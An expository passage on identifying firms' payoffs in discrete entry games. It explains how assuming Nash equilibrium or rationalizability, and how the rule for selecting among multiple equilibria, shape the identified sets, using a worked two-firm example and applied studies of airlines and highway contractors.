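# Identifying Preferences in Discrete Games of Complete Information: How the Choice of Solution Concept Affects Econometric Inference

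## What is being inferred, and why does it depend on how players are assumed to behave?

Econometrics, the branch of economics that fits economic models to data, is often used to infer what people or firms want from what they do. Identifying preferences in a discrete game of complete information means doing this for the players in a game, which is any situation where what one party gets also depends on what the others do. The game is discrete when each player picks from a finite list of actions, such as opening a shop in a town or not. It has complete information when every player knows every player's payoffs, meaning what each stands to gain or lose from each combination of actions. The analyst doesn't know the payoffs and wants to recover them from the players' choices. Economists have done this for firms entering markets, husbands and wives deciding whether to work, and contractors deciding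 whether to bid on highway projects in California.

In econometrics, identification concerns what an analyst could learn from unlimited data, without sampling error. If two different sets of payoffs would always produce the same choices, more observations will not distinguish them. The analyst then needs another kind of data or another assumption, and in games the most important assumption is usually the one about how players choose their actions.

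### One chooser, then two

A commuter who could take the bus or the train takes the train. If she picks what she likes best, she prefers the train, at least that morning and at those fares. With data on thousands of commuters facing different fares, an analyst can estimate how much money a quicker journey is worth to them. Both inferences assume that people pick what they like best, but this assumption is mild enough to overlook.

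A pharmacy chain might stay out of a small town because the town is too poor to support a pharmacy, or because the town could support one but the chain expected a competitor to enter. The analyst observes the same decision in both cases. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, describe a discrete game as a standard model of individual choice in which a player's payoff also depends on the actions of others. The chain must therefore predict its competitors' actions to compare its own payoffs, and its prediction does not appear in the data.

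### The running example

Two firms, Firm 1 and Firm 2, each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns 0. A firm that enters alone earns its monopoly profit, m₁ or m₂. If both enter, each earns its monopoly profit minus a positive competition effect, c₁ or c₂, the amount it loses because its rival also entered.

Suppose Firm 1 thinks Firm 2 will enter with probability p. Entering then brings Firm 1 an expected m₁ − p·c₁, and Firm 1 enters if that is above zero. There are three cases:

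- If m₁ is below 0, Firm 1 loses money even without a rival. Staying out is dominant, meaning that it is the better action whatever Firm 2 does.
- If m₁ is above c₁, Firm 1 makes money even against a rival, so entering is dominant.
- If m₁ lies between 0 and c₁, Firm 1 wants to enter when it expects to be alone and wants to stay out when it expects company. With m₁ = 0.2 and c₁ = 0.5, for instance, it enters if it puts the chance of a rival below 40%.

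The same holds for Firm 2. When both firms' monopoly profits lie between 0 and the competition effect, neither firm has a dominant action, and payoffs alone do not determine the outcome.

The analyst observes many such markets. Monopoly profits differ between them for reasons the firms know and the analyst does not, such as a cheap lease or a manager with local contacts. These hidden components of profit are called payoff shocks. The analyst cannot recover the shock in any one market, but can assume a distribution for shocks across markets and ask how often each outcome would then occur. The choice frequencies are the shares of markets in which each outcome actually occurs. The analyst infers payoffs by finding those that would reproduce these frequencies.

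In applied work, monopoly profit also depends on market characteristics that the analyst observes. In the standard version, set out in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), it is a weighted sum of these characteristics, with unknown weights, plus a normally distributed shock that may be correlated across the two firms. The example here leaves out the observed characteristics and the correlation, so m₁ and m₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The analyst knows this distribution, and the only unknown payoff parameters are c₁ and c₂. Setting the standard deviation to 1 loses no generality, because entry depends only on the sign of profit and doubling every profit would change no decision. It does fix the units, so a competition effect of 0.5 is half a standard deviation of monopoly profit.

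The data are artificial, so the results can be checked against the true values. Both competition effects are 0.5. The table shows what happens for each combination of monopoly profits, with the share of markets in brackets.

| | m₂ below 0 | m₂ between 0 and 0.5 | m₂ above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **m₁ below 0** | nobody enters (0.250) | Firm 2 only (0.096) | Firm 2 only (0.154) |
| **m₁ between 0 and 0.5** | Firm 1 only (0.096) | depends on beliefs (0.037) | Firm 2 only (0.059) |
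| **m₁ above 0.5** | Firm 1 only (0.154) | Firm 1 only (0.059) | both enter (0.095) |

In the middle cell, Firm 2 always enters alone. Summed over the cells, the frequencies the analyst observes are 0.250 for no entry, 0.309 for entry by Firm 1 alone, 0.346 for entry by Firm 2 alone, and 0.095 for entry by both.

A crude calculation shows how much the estimate of c₁ depends on Firm 1's beliefs. Firm 1 enters in 0.309 + 0.095 = 0.404 of markets. Suppose it attaches the same probability p to Firm 2's entry in every market, so that it enters whenever m₁ exceeds p·c₁. A standard normal variable exceeds 0.24 in 40.4% of draws, so the analyst learns only that p·c₁ is about 0.24. Then c₁ is 0.24 if Firm 1 is sure that Firm 2 will enter, 0.48 if it thinks the odds are even, and 0.97 if it thinks the chance is one in four. A fixed p is a poor description of firms that know each other's profits, and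 the joint frequencies would give more information than one firm's entry rate. But even in better models, it is hard to distinguish a mild reaction to a rival the firm is sure will enter from a strong reaction to a rival it thinks is unlikely to enter.

### Solution concepts

A solution concept is a rule for which outcomes can occur given the players' payoffs. The usual choice is Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. It is pure if nobody randomises and mixed if somebody does. Kashaev and Salcedo (2019), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, point out that the classic empirical approach treats each player's choice as a best response to the choices the others actually made, as if each player had predicted them correctly. This amounts to assuming a pure Nash equilibrium.

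Rational players can still guess their rivals' actions wrongly. Rationalizability is a weaker requirement that allows for this. It removes every strategy that is never a best response to any belief, then every strategy that is never a best response once the rivals' removed strategies are ruled out, and so on. Play that survives k rounds has level-k rationality. In the cell where m₁ is between 0 and 0.5 and m₂ is above 0.5, Firm 1 may still do either thing after one round. But Firm 2 will enter, and if Firm 1 works that out, the next round removes Firm 1's entry. In the middle cell, Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008) show in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* that both actions remain rational for both firms after any number of rounds, so any of the four outcomes can happen.

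The choice between these rules changes what the analyst can infer from a single market. If both firms have entered, pure Nash equilibrium implies that each at least breaks even with the other present, so m₁ is at least c₁ and m₂ at least c₂. If the analyst assumes only that each firm did the best it could under some belief, m₁ and m₂ need only be at least 0, since each firm may have expected to be alone. If neither firm has entered, pure Nash equilibrium implies that neither could have made money there alone, but under the weaker assumption each may have stayed out because it expected the other to enter. If only one firm has entered, both assumptions imply that the entrant's monopoly profit is at least 0 and that the absent firm's is no greater than its competition effect.

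The data often show only that a solution concept could have produced the observed frequencies. Kashaev and Salcedo call a solution concept discernible when the data can show whether players followed it.

### Selection rules and identified sets

Even when Nash equilibrium is the right assumption, it does not always predict a single outcome. In the middle cell, Firm 1 entering alone and Firm 2 entering alone are both equilibria, and there is also a mixed equilibrium in which any of the four outcomes can occur. The payoff values at which a solution concept allows more than one outcome form the region of multiplicity. The selection rule specifies how often each allowed outcome occurs there, and the analyst usually does not know it. In the artificial data, Firm 2 always enters alone in this region.

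Under pure Nash equilibrium, the data contain too few informative frequencies to determine the competition effects. Markets stay empty when both monopoly profits are negative. This happens with probability 0.250 whatever the competition effects are, so the frequency of empty markets contains no information about them. Because the four frequencies must sum to one, only two informative numbers remain to determine the three unknowns c₁, c₂ and the share of the middle region that goes to Firm 2. The firms are in fact identical, and Firm 2 is alone more often than Firm 1 (0.346 against 0.309) only because of the selection rule. An analyst who doesn't know the rule might conclude that Firm 2 suffers less from competition.

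The answer to such a problem is often a set. This identified set contains all the payoff parameters that could have produced the observed frequencies under the assumptions. If it has only one member, the parameters are point identified. The set is sharp if it reflects every implication of the assumptions, so that nobody could shrink it without assuming more. Molinari calls a set that contains the sharp set, and perhaps other values too, an outer region.

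*Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) illustrates these terms with an example. Monopoly profits are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so at least one firm always enters, and firms play pure-strategy Nash equilibria. Suppose Firm 1 enters alone in a third of markets, Firm 2 enters alone in a third, and both enter in a third. The frequency of joint entry implies that the competition effects satisfy (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) = 1/3. This equation alone allows a curve of values of (c₁, c₂) from (0, 2/3) to (2/3, 0), which is an outer region. The other two frequencies narrow this to the part of the curve between (1/3, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/3), which is the sharp region. At (1/3, 1/2), Firm 2 is the only entrant in every market with multiple equilibria, and at (1/2, 1/3), Firm 1 is. Points in between correspond to some division of those markets between the firms, and we could not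 tell which point is right from any amount of data of this kind.

### Variables that move one firm only

Better data can sometimes make up for not knowing the selection rule. Suppose the analyst also observes how far each market is from each firm's existing network, a measure used in airline studies, as Kashaev and Salcedo note. An exclusion restriction is the assumption that such a variable affects play only through one player's payoff. Large support is the assumption that it takes values extreme enough to determine that player's choice whatever the rivals do.

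We can combine the two in the running example. In markets so remote from Firm 2 that it would never enter, Firm 1 decides as the commuter does and enters when m₁ is above 0, which is half the time. In markets so convenient for Firm 2 that it always enters, Firm 1 enters only when m₁ is above c₁. The analyst would find Firm 1 in 30.9% of these markets, and a standard normal variable exceeds 0.5 in 30.9% of draws, so c₁ = 0.5. The region of multiplicity plays no part in this argument, which also assumes much less than Nash equilibrium. Firm 1 only has to realise that Firm 2's choice is certain and respond sensibly. Bajari and colleagues call this kind of argument identification at infinity. Its weakness is that it depends on markets at the far edges of the data, where there may be few or none. The artificial data include no variable for how convenient a market is for Firm 2.

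### Where the approach came from

Paul Bjorn and Quang Vuong applied Nash equilibrium to this problem in a 1984 working paper, *Simultaneous Equations Models for Dummy Endogenous Variables*, later published in French as *Modèles d'équations simultanées pour variables endogènes fictives* (1997). They studied whether a husband and wife each take paid work. Existing models put each spouse's decision into the other's equation, and were logically consistent only if one of the two effects was zero, so that one spouse ignored the other. Bjorn and Vuong kept both effects and assumed instead that the couple's decisions form a Nash equilibrium. Each spouse can react to the other in four ways, which makes sixteen combinations. Twelve have one pure equilibrium, two have two equilibria, and two have none. Where there were two, they gave each a probability of one half, and where there were none, they gave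 each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter, partly to make estimation easier. Using data on 2,020 American couples from the 1982 Panel Study of Income Dynamics, they estimated that a wife's job made work less attractive to her husband, as they expected, and that a husband's job made work more attractive to his wife, which they could not explain. When the two effects have opposite signs, some couples have no pure equilibrium, so the fitted model's predictions for those couples came from the assumed one-quarter probabilities rather than from Nash play. Bjorn and Vuong acknowledged that other solution concepts might suit couples better. A year later, in *Econometric Modeling of a Stackelberg Game* (1985), they let one spouse decide first, and Kooreman's *Estimation of Econometric Models of Some Discrete Games* (1994) compared several such concepts on Dutch households.

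Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss applied this idea to small-town businesses. Bresnahan and Reiss (1990) studied car dealers in isolated markets. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, then counted doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in 202 isolated American towns. They could infer profits from the counts because, if a town has two dentists, a second dentist can cover his costs there and a third could not. They estimated that a lone druggist or tire dealer needed a town of about 500 people, and a lone doctor or dentist 700 to 900. If a second firm needs more than twice the population that supported the first, either its entry reduced profits per customer or it had higher costs, which they thought less likely. Nearly all the change in competition came with the second and third firms. Price data from one of the trades, which do not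 depend on the entry assumption, showed the same pattern. Using the number of firms also removes the need for a selection rule. In the running example, exactly one firm enters in 0.655 of markets, regardless of which firm enters in the middle region. But the count does not show which firm entered, so it cannot separate c₁ from c₂. This was not a problem for Bresnahan and Reiss because they assumed that all firms in a town shared the same unobserved profit. If the analyst also imposes c₁ = c₂, the 0.095 of markets with two firms gives the correct answer of 0.5.

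## What does Nash equilibrium reveal when it predicts more than one outcome?

Analysts usually estimate a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. This requires the model to give each outcome a probability, and the probabilities must add to one. In the entry game, the shares of markets in which each outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium add to more than one. At the true competition effects of 0.5, an empty market is an equilibrium in 0.250 of markets, joint entry in 0.095, and entry by Firm 1 alone and by Firm 2 alone in 0.346 each, for a total of 1.037. The excess of 0.037 is the share of markets in the middle region, which is counted twice because either firm could be the only entrant there.

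An analyst who maximised this "likelihood" anyway would overstate the competition effects, because larger effects enlarge the region that is counted twice. With unlimited artificial data, the estimates would be 0.79 for c₁ and 0.72 for c₂.

The probabilities can also add to less than one. Suppose Firm 2 is an imitator that gains 0.5 when Firm 1 is present, while Firm 1 still loses 0.5 when Firm 2 is present. If m₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and m₂ between −0.5 and 0, Firm 1 wants to enter only if Firm 2 stays out, and Firm 2 wants to enter only if Firm 1 does too. Whatever the firms do, one of them would rather switch, so there is no pure equilibrium in that region, and the outcome probabilities add to 0.963. Bajari and colleagues show the same problem with matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Small changes to its payoffs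 do not create a pure equilibrium, so a model that allows such payoffs and only pure strategies will predict no outcome for some share of the data.

*Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) separated these two failures, which earlier work had tended to treat as one. *Structural modeling of simultaneous discrete choice* (Chesher and Rosen, 2020) calls a model incomplete if it predicts several outcomes at some values of the shocks, and incoherent if it predicts none. An incoherent model needs to be changed, for instance by allowing mixed strategies or by ruling out effects of opposite sign. An incomplete model does not specify which outcome is selected, but its predictions can still be right. In the middle region, pure Nash equilibrium implies that exactly one firm enters, regardless of how the market selects that firm. Tamer showed that such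 a model can contain enough information to identify the payoffs, and that using the multiplicity gives more precise estimates than existing methods did.

Bjorn and Vuong had dealt with both problems by assuming fixed probabilities. Later work on multiple equilibria has mostly taken one of four routes.

### Counting entrants, or putting them in order

Bresnahan and Reiss avoided the problem by modelling only the number of firms, and Steven Berry did the same in a 1992 study of airlines. The count cannot separate c₁ from c₂, and its prediction is unique only under certain assumptions about payoffs. The analyst must know that firms hurt one another. If each gained from the other's presence, the two equilibria would be "both enter" and "neither enters", which differ in number. With more than two firms, the firms must also be alike in how much they hurt one another. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009),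 in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, describe a market with one large firm and two small ones. Suppose each firm earns 1 alone. A small firm lowers the large one's profit by 0.6 and the other small one's by 0.3, and the large firm lowers each small one's by 1.2. The large firm alone is an equilibrium, since a small entrant would lose 0.2. The two small firms together are another, since each earns 0.7 and the large firm would lose 0.2 by joining them. The first equilibrium has one entrant and the second has two, so the model no longer predicts a single count.

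Imposing an order of entry keeps the firms' identities. If Firm 1 decides first in the middle region, it enters, knowing that Firm 2 will then stay out. Every market now has one predicted outcome and the likelihood works. But the order matters for the answer. An analyst who gave Firm 1 the first move would expect to see it alone whenever m₁ is above 0 and m₂ is below c₂. The observed frequency of 0.309 would then require that m₂ fall below c₂ in 0.618 of markets, which puts c₂ at 0.30, and the frequency of joint entry would put c₁ at 0.68. Giving Firm 2 the first move leads to the true values, 0.5 and 0.5. Both versions fit the four frequencies perfectly, so nothing in the data would warn the analyst who chose the wrong one. (Here the order only picks between equilibria, though it is also a claim about how firms behave.)

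### Estimating the selection rule

Bajari and colleagues estimate how equilibria are selected. Their model gives each equilibrium a probability proportional to exp(β·y), where y lists features of the equilibrium, such as whether it is in pure strategies or gives the highest joint profit, and β is a list of weights estimated together with the payoffs. This makes the model complete, so the analyst can simulate it to forecast outcomes under a different policy. Bounds on payoffs alone do not allow such forecasts without a further assumption about selection.

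The analyst must recover both the payoffs and the selection rule from the same data. In a general two-by-two game where no observed characteristics vary across markets, only three of the four outcome frequencies are informative, and there are four payoffs to find. The payoffs would therefore not be identified even if the analyst knew the selection rule. The running example has fewer unknowns, but still one more than its frequencies can identify.

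The analyst can therefore learn about selection only by assuming something about payoffs, and about payoffs only by assuming something about selection. If the analyst assumes c₁ = c₂, the joint entry rate implies that both equal 0.5. Firm 1 alone is then the only equilibrium in 0.309 of markets, which is exactly the share in which Firm 1 is observed alone, so all the contested markets must go to Firm 2, which is correct. If the analyst instead assumes that each equilibrium is equally likely, as Bjorn and Vuong did, the estimates become 0.60 for c₁ and 0.39 for c₂. Competition then appears to hurt Firm 1 about 50% more than Firm 2, although the two firms are identical.

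Variables that affect only one firm's payoff can supply the missing equations. Suppose that each of two firms has its own cost, which takes ten values. There are 100 combinations of costs, each with three informative frequencies, which gives 300 equations. A firm's payoff from entering depends on its own cost and on whether the rival enters, so the two firms have 40 payoffs. That leaves 260 equations for the selection rule, which is enough if the rule isn't too complicated. Having enough equations is necessary but doesn't guarantee a single solution, as Kline (2016) notes in *The empirical content of games with bounded regressors*.

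### Leaving selection free

The remaining approach is to assume nothing about which equilibrium is selected and accept a range of payoffs. Tamer did this for two players, and Ciliberto and Tamer extended it to larger games. Any selection rule assigns probabilities between 0 and 1, so an outcome must occur at least as often as it is the only equilibrium and at most as often as it is an equilibrium, unique or not.

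The artificial data show how much can be learned this way. Let q₁ be the probability that m₁ exceeds c₁, and q₂ the probability that m₂ exceeds c₂. Monopoly profits are standard normal, so each value of q corresponds to one value of the competition effect c, and a larger c means a smaller q.

1. **Joint entry.** Both firms enter only when each can make money against the other, and this is then the only equilibrium. So q₁ × q₂ = 0.0952. On its own, this equation allows every pair (c₁, c₂) on a curve from (0, 0.88) to (0.88, 0).

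2. **The least often Firm 1 can be alone.** Firm 1 alone is the only equilibrium when m₁ is above 0 and m₂ is below 0, which has probability 0.25. It is also the only equilibrium when m₁ is above c₁ and m₂ lies between 0 and c₂, which has probability q₁ × (0.5 − q₂). Using the joint-entry equation, the total is 0.25 + 0.5q₁ − 0.0952. This cannot exceed the observed 0.3091, so q₁ is at most 0.309 and c₁ is at least 0.50.

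3. **The most often Firm 1 can be alone.** Firm 1 alone is an equilibrium whenever m₁ is above 0 and m₂ is below c₂, which has probability 0.5 × (1 − q₂). This must be at least 0.3091, so q₂ is at most 0.382 and c₂ is at least 0.30.

4. **Back to the curve.** Since the product of q₁ and q₂ is fixed, an upper limit on one is a lower limit on the other. With q₁ at most 0.309, q₂ is at least 0.309 and c₂ is at most 0.50. With q₂ at most 0.382, q₁ is at least 0.249 and c₁ is at most 0.68.

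The same limits for Firm 2 alone add nothing, because the four frequencies sum to one. What survives is the stretch of curve from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.68, 0.30). Each point on it goes with one way of dividing the contested markets:

| Share of contested markets that go to Firm 2 | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| three quarters | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| half | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| one quarter | 0.64 | 0.34 |
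| none | 0.68 | 0.30 |

This answer is fairly informative because it shows that competition hurts both firms and narrows each effect to a range of about 0.2. But the true values lie at the end of the curve, and at every other point competition hurts Firm 1 more. An analyst who reported the middle of the set as a best guess would make the same mistake as one who assumed equal selection probabilities.

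The two ranges are also less informative than the curve. The pair (0.50, 0.30) lies within both ranges, but it would imply a joint entry rate of 0.118, well above the observed 0.095. Applied papers usually report one interval per parameter, which loses this information. Allowing mixed equilibria would change the set, since joint entry could then happen in the contested markets too.

### Variables that settle the rival's choice

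Better data can shorten the curve, even to a point. Suppose that in some markets Firm 2 has a depot nearby, which adds 0.5 to its monopoly profit and leaves Firm 1's unchanged. We can infer the depot's value from the share of empty markets, which falls from 0.250 to 0.154. Joint entry rises from 0.095 to 0.154. At the far end of the curve, where the effects are 0.68 and 0.30, joint entry with a depot would reach only 0.144. Only (0.50, 0.50) fits the markets both with and without a depot. Neither calculation involves the contested region, so the result doesn't depend on the selection rule.

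A modest shift is enough here because the analyst knows that the shocks are normal and independent. Under a different distribution, the same frequencies would imply different competition effects, and economic theory rarely determines the distribution of the shocks. Identification at infinity relies less on an assumed distribution. Ciliberto and Tamer's version requires each firm to have its own excluded variable, which ranges over all real numbers and is independent of the shocks. In markets where one firm would never enter, the other's entry rate at different values of its own variable reveals the whole distribution of its profit, and the rate of joint entry then identifies the competition effects. Bajari and colleagues also recover the selection rule, using markets where the observed parts of payoffs are so large that the shocks hardly matter. The analyst effectively knows the payoffs there,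 so the choice frequencies show how often each equilibrium occurs. To extend this result to ordinary markets, they must assume that selection depends only on relative payoffs, so that doubling every payoff would not affect it.

Few datasets come close to meeting these requirements. In the airline study below, one of the excluded variables is the share of an airport's routes that an airline serves, which cannot exceed one. Even an unbounded variable may rarely reach the values needed. Suppose Firm 2's convenience varies across markets with the same spread as monopoly profit. For Firm 2 to enter with 99% probability even against Firm 1, its convenience must be about 2.8 standard deviations above average, which happens in roughly one market in 420. The airline study's sample of 2,742 markets would contain six or seven such markets. An entry rate based on so few markets has a standard error of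 about 0.18. Changing that rate by one standard error in either direction would give estimates of c₁ ranging from near 0 to above 1.

Kline showed that large support is unnecessary if the distribution of the shocks has a single highest peak, whatever its shape otherwise. His argument uses the two outcomes that never occur in the contested region, the empty market and joint entry. Suppose each firm has an observed cost, measured relative to some benchmark, that lowers its monopoly profit. Raising one firm's cost makes some markets empty, and raising both costs together makes slightly more markets empty than the two separate changes would in total. These extra markets are the ones where both firms were on the verge of entering. Measuring this extra effect at many combinations of costs shows how densely the shocks cluster at each point, and therefore where the peak is. Repeating the exercise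 with joint entry gives a second map of the same shape, but its peak is shifted by c₁ and c₂ because each firm now needs that much more to enter. The shift between the two peaks therefore gives both competition effects.

The costs must vary enough to reach both peaks, but they need not take extreme values. The analyst must also know, or first estimate, whether firms hurt or help one another. The main drawback is imprecision. In a two-firm game, under assumptions Kline considers realistic, the error in the competition effect shrinks with the fourth root of the number of markets. Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary estimator, and the estimates are less precise with more firms. In his simulations with a true effect of −0.2, the average estimate was −0.193 with 500 markets and −0.216 with 1,000. The middle half of the estimates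 spanned a range of 0.195 with 500 markets and 0.160 with 1,000, so a single dataset of this size often gives an estimate that is off by half or more.

Some of this slowness comes from the problem itself. Fisher information measures how precisely the data can determine a parameter. Kline cites a result by Khan and Nekipelov that it is zero for the interaction effect in certain games of complete information, so no well-behaved estimator of that effect can converge at the usual speed. Khan and Nekipelov (2018) find that the Fisher information is positive when players have private information.

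### Airlines

Ciliberto and Tamer applied the bounds to American air routes in the second quarter of 2001. Their data covered 2,742 markets, each a trip between two airports in either direction, with or without a stop. About 7% of the markets had no carrier, 31% had one and 26% had two. The players were American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of four medium-sized national airlines, and a group of small low-cost carriers. With six players, there are 64 possible market structures.

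For each candidate set of payoffs, they drew many random shocks and checked which of the 64 structures were pure equilibria. If a structure was the only equilibrium in a draw, that draw raised both the lower and upper bounds on the structure's probability. If it was one of several, the draw raised only the upper bound. They then looked for the payoffs whose bounds came closest to containing the observed frequencies. The bounds do not use the requirement that selection probabilities sum to one across outcomes, so the resulting set of payoffs may be larger than necessary. Each reported range is one side of the smallest box that contains a 95% confidence region, and the box may include combinations of payoffs that the region excludes.

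Two variables served as exclusion restrictions. One was airport presence, an airline's share of the routes served from the two airports. The other was a proxy for cost, the extra distance a passenger would fly by connecting through the airline's nearest hub. In one version of the model, a rival's airport presence also made it a stronger competitor, so only the cost variable remained as an exclusion restriction.

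"Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets" first assumes, like Berry, that all airlines affect one another equally, and estimates a competition effect between −14.2 and −10.6 on the model's profit scale. When the effect can differ by airline, the estimates are −10.9 to −8.8 for American's effect on its rivals and −19.6 to −14.6 for that of the small low-cost carriers. The estimated effect of route distance on profit also changes, from between 4.4 and 7.0 to between 0.1 and 1.0. Assuming that all competitors are alike had therefore distorted estimates that seem unrelated to competition.

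With unequal effects, the model had equilibria with different numbers of entrants in 52% of markets. This is the study's strongest evidence against modelling only the number of entrants, at least for airlines. Airlines with more presence at an airport were also more damaging competitors. In the version that allowed for this and for correlated shocks, Delta's entry reduced the chance that American served the market by as much as 33%, but reduced the chance that a small low-cost carrier did by only 3%.

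The model still predicted outcomes poorly. When the effects were equal across airlines, at least one of its equilibria matched the observed outcome in 33% of markets. Letting the effects differ by airline did not change this share, but it brought the predicted frequencies closer to the observed ones.

They then simulated the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that protected Dallas/Fort Worth airport by limiting flights from its rival, Dallas Love Field, to Texas and a few other states. Across the 93 markets out of Love Field, repeal lowered the predicted probability that a market had no service by 0.64, with a range of 0.62 to 0.65 across the estimated set. This forecast is the most solid because an empty market is never one of several equilibria when firms hurt one another. For individual airlines, the model gives only upper limits. Southwest could serve at most 47% of the new markets,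 American 46% and Delta 50%. For the small low-cost carriers, the limit was 38% with correlated shocks and 85% with independent ones, so it depends heavily on the specification.

Ciliberto and Tamer worried that the effects were too large. They pointed out that after a partial repeal in October 2006, Southwest began offering one-stop or connecting trips from Love Field to 43 cities outside the old zone. This suggests that the law had been holding back service, but it does not test the size of the forecast. The study also treats each airline's network as fixed, though a repeal might well change it. In a later model, presented in *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer 2015, published 2021), airlines set prices after they enter.

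Computation has limited this approach more than theory has. Koh (2026), in *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information*, cites a 2021 application of the method that took about a week to run. His shortcut keeps only the upper limits, under which an outcome's probability cannot exceed the probability that it is an equilibrium. With convenient assumptions about the shocks, these limits have simple formulas, so a computer can quickly search for parameter values that satisfy them. In an entry game between Walmart and Kmart, Koh obtained ranges for nine parameters in 112 seconds. An approximate search for the full set took 3.9 hours of computing time, even after the quick method had narrowed the search area.

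In the artificial data, the shortcut of using only the upper limits leaves c₁ between 0.50 and 0.68 and c₂ between 0.30 and 0.50, the same ranges as before. An analyst who wants one interval per firm would lose nothing in this example. But the shortcut also allows every pair of values between the curve and the corner at (0.50, 0.30), because nothing now rules out values that predict too much joint entry.

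### Highway contractors

Bajari and colleagues used their method to study which firms bid for highway paving contracts in California in 1999 and 2000. The state awarded 414 contracts worth $1.3 billion, and 271 firms submitted 1,938 bids. A one-shot simultaneous game suits this setting because each contract is a single job with a fixed deadline, and it is illegal for firms to discuss with rivals whether to bid. To keep the computation manageable, Bajari and colleagues modelled the bidding decisions of the four largest firms and took the other firms' decisions as given.

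They first used the bids to estimate what each firm could expect to earn from a contract against each possible set of rivals. The median profit margin was 2.7% and the mean 6.4%. They then estimated the selection rule and each firm's cost of preparing a bid. The estimated cost ranged from about $23,000 for Granite Construction, which bid on 59% of contracts, to about $235,000 for M. C. M. Construction, which bid on 1.4%. M. C. M.'s estimated cost is about 7% of the average winning bid, compared with about 1% in an industry guide. M. C. M. won two contracts worth a total of $89 million, so it may have ignored ordinary paving jobs. In this model, any such reason for not bidding raises the estimated cost of bidding.

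The results on equilibrium selection are more original. Maximising joint profit had a weight of 6.4, which makes an equilibrium that does so about 600 times as likely as an otherwise similar one that does not. Bajari and colleagues interpret this as a sign of tacit collusion. Equilibria were much less likely if another equilibrium would have left all the firms better off, with a weight of −5.4. The 95% intervals for both weights exclude zero by a wide margin.

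Bajari and colleagues also conclude that firms are more likely to play a mixed equilibrium, which would be a problem for the airline study and others that allow only pure ones. The evidence for this is weaker. The weight on pure strategies is −1.35, which makes a pure equilibrium about a quarter as likely as a comparable mixed one, but the interval runs from −2.49 to 0.20 and so includes zero, or no difference. The model also gives a separate weight of 4.4 to the pure equilibrium with the highest Nash product (the product of the firms' payoffs). Together, the two weights make that equilibrium about 20 times as likely as an otherwise similar mixed one.

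## How is the full set of payoffs that fit the data found, and what does a small or empty set mean?

The airline study checked whether the observed frequency of each market structure fell between a lower and an upper limit implied by the model. For two firms playing pure Nash equilibria, these limits use everything the model implies, so the curve from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.68, 0.30) in the running example is the sharp set. Molinari notes that with more firms, more actions or mixed strategies, the same limits give only an outer region, so some of the payoffs they allow may not fit the data under any selection rule.

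### Groups of outcomes

Suppose two cafés, Firms 1 and 2, can each make a profit in any town in the sample, but only if the other stays out. Exactly one of them enters each town, and the analyst doesn't know how that one is selected. Firm 3 is a pharmacy, and it and the cafés don't affect each other's profits. Its profit from entering is an unknown average plus a standard normal shock, and it enters if that profit is above zero. In the data, Firm 1 is alone in 30% of towns, Firm 2 is alone in 30%, Firms 1 and 3 are together in 20%, and Firms 2 and 3 are together in 20%.

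Let s be the share of towns where the pharmacy is profitable. Firm 1 can be alone only where the pharmacy stays out, so the share of towns with that outcome, 0.3, cannot exceed 1 − s. Firms 1 and 3 can be together only where the pharmacy enters, so the share with that outcome, 0.2, cannot exceed s. The other two outcomes give the same limits. None of the four outcomes is ever the only equilibrium, so there are no useful lower limits. So s can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, and the pharmacy's average profit can be anywhere between −0.84 and 0.52.

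But the pharmacy is open in 40% of towns, so s is 0.4 and its average profit is −0.25. The separate limits don't detect this because each allows its own outcome to occur in all the available towns. "Firm 1 alone" and "Firm 2 alone" can't both occur in the same town, and together they must account for 60% of the available towns.

Galichon and Henry (2011), in *Set Identification in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, apply the limit to every group of outcomes. The observed frequency of a group cannot exceed the share of markets in which at least one member of the group is an equilibrium. More importantly, they show that if every group passes, some selection rule reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. One can picture assigning the observed outcomes to markets, each of which can take only one of its own equilibria. The assignment fails only if some group of outcomes has too few markets that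 can take it. The analyst therefore never has to write down a selection rule, which could depend on the hidden shocks in any way.

In the running example, the inequality for the group of outcomes "exactly one firm enters" excludes the corner (0.50, 0.30), which the shortcut of keeping only the upper limits on single outcomes could not rule out. At that point, pure Nash equilibrium allows exactly one firm to enter in at most 0.632 of markets, but the share in the data is 0.655.

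The difficulty is the number of inequalities, because there is one for each group of market structures. Three firms have 8 possible market structures, which form 256 groups. The six players in the airline study have 64 structures and about 18 quintillion groups. Most of the inequalities follow from the others, and Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, cite an algorithm that removes all the redundant ones within seconds in entry games that start with 10¹⁴ inequalities.

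### When firms randomise

In one market from the running example, each monopoly profit is half the competition effect, with m₁ and m₂ equal to 0.25 and c₁ and c₂ equal to 0.5. Either firm entering alone is a pure equilibrium. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm randomises only if it is indifferent between entering and staying out. If Firm 2 enters with probability p, Firm 1 expects 0.25 − 0.5p from entering, which is zero when p is one half. The same calculation applies to Firm 2, so in the mixed equilibrium each firm independently enters half the time and all four outcomes are equally likely.

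| Equilibrium | Nobody | Firm 1 only | Firm 2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 enters | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm 2 enters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each enters half the time | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

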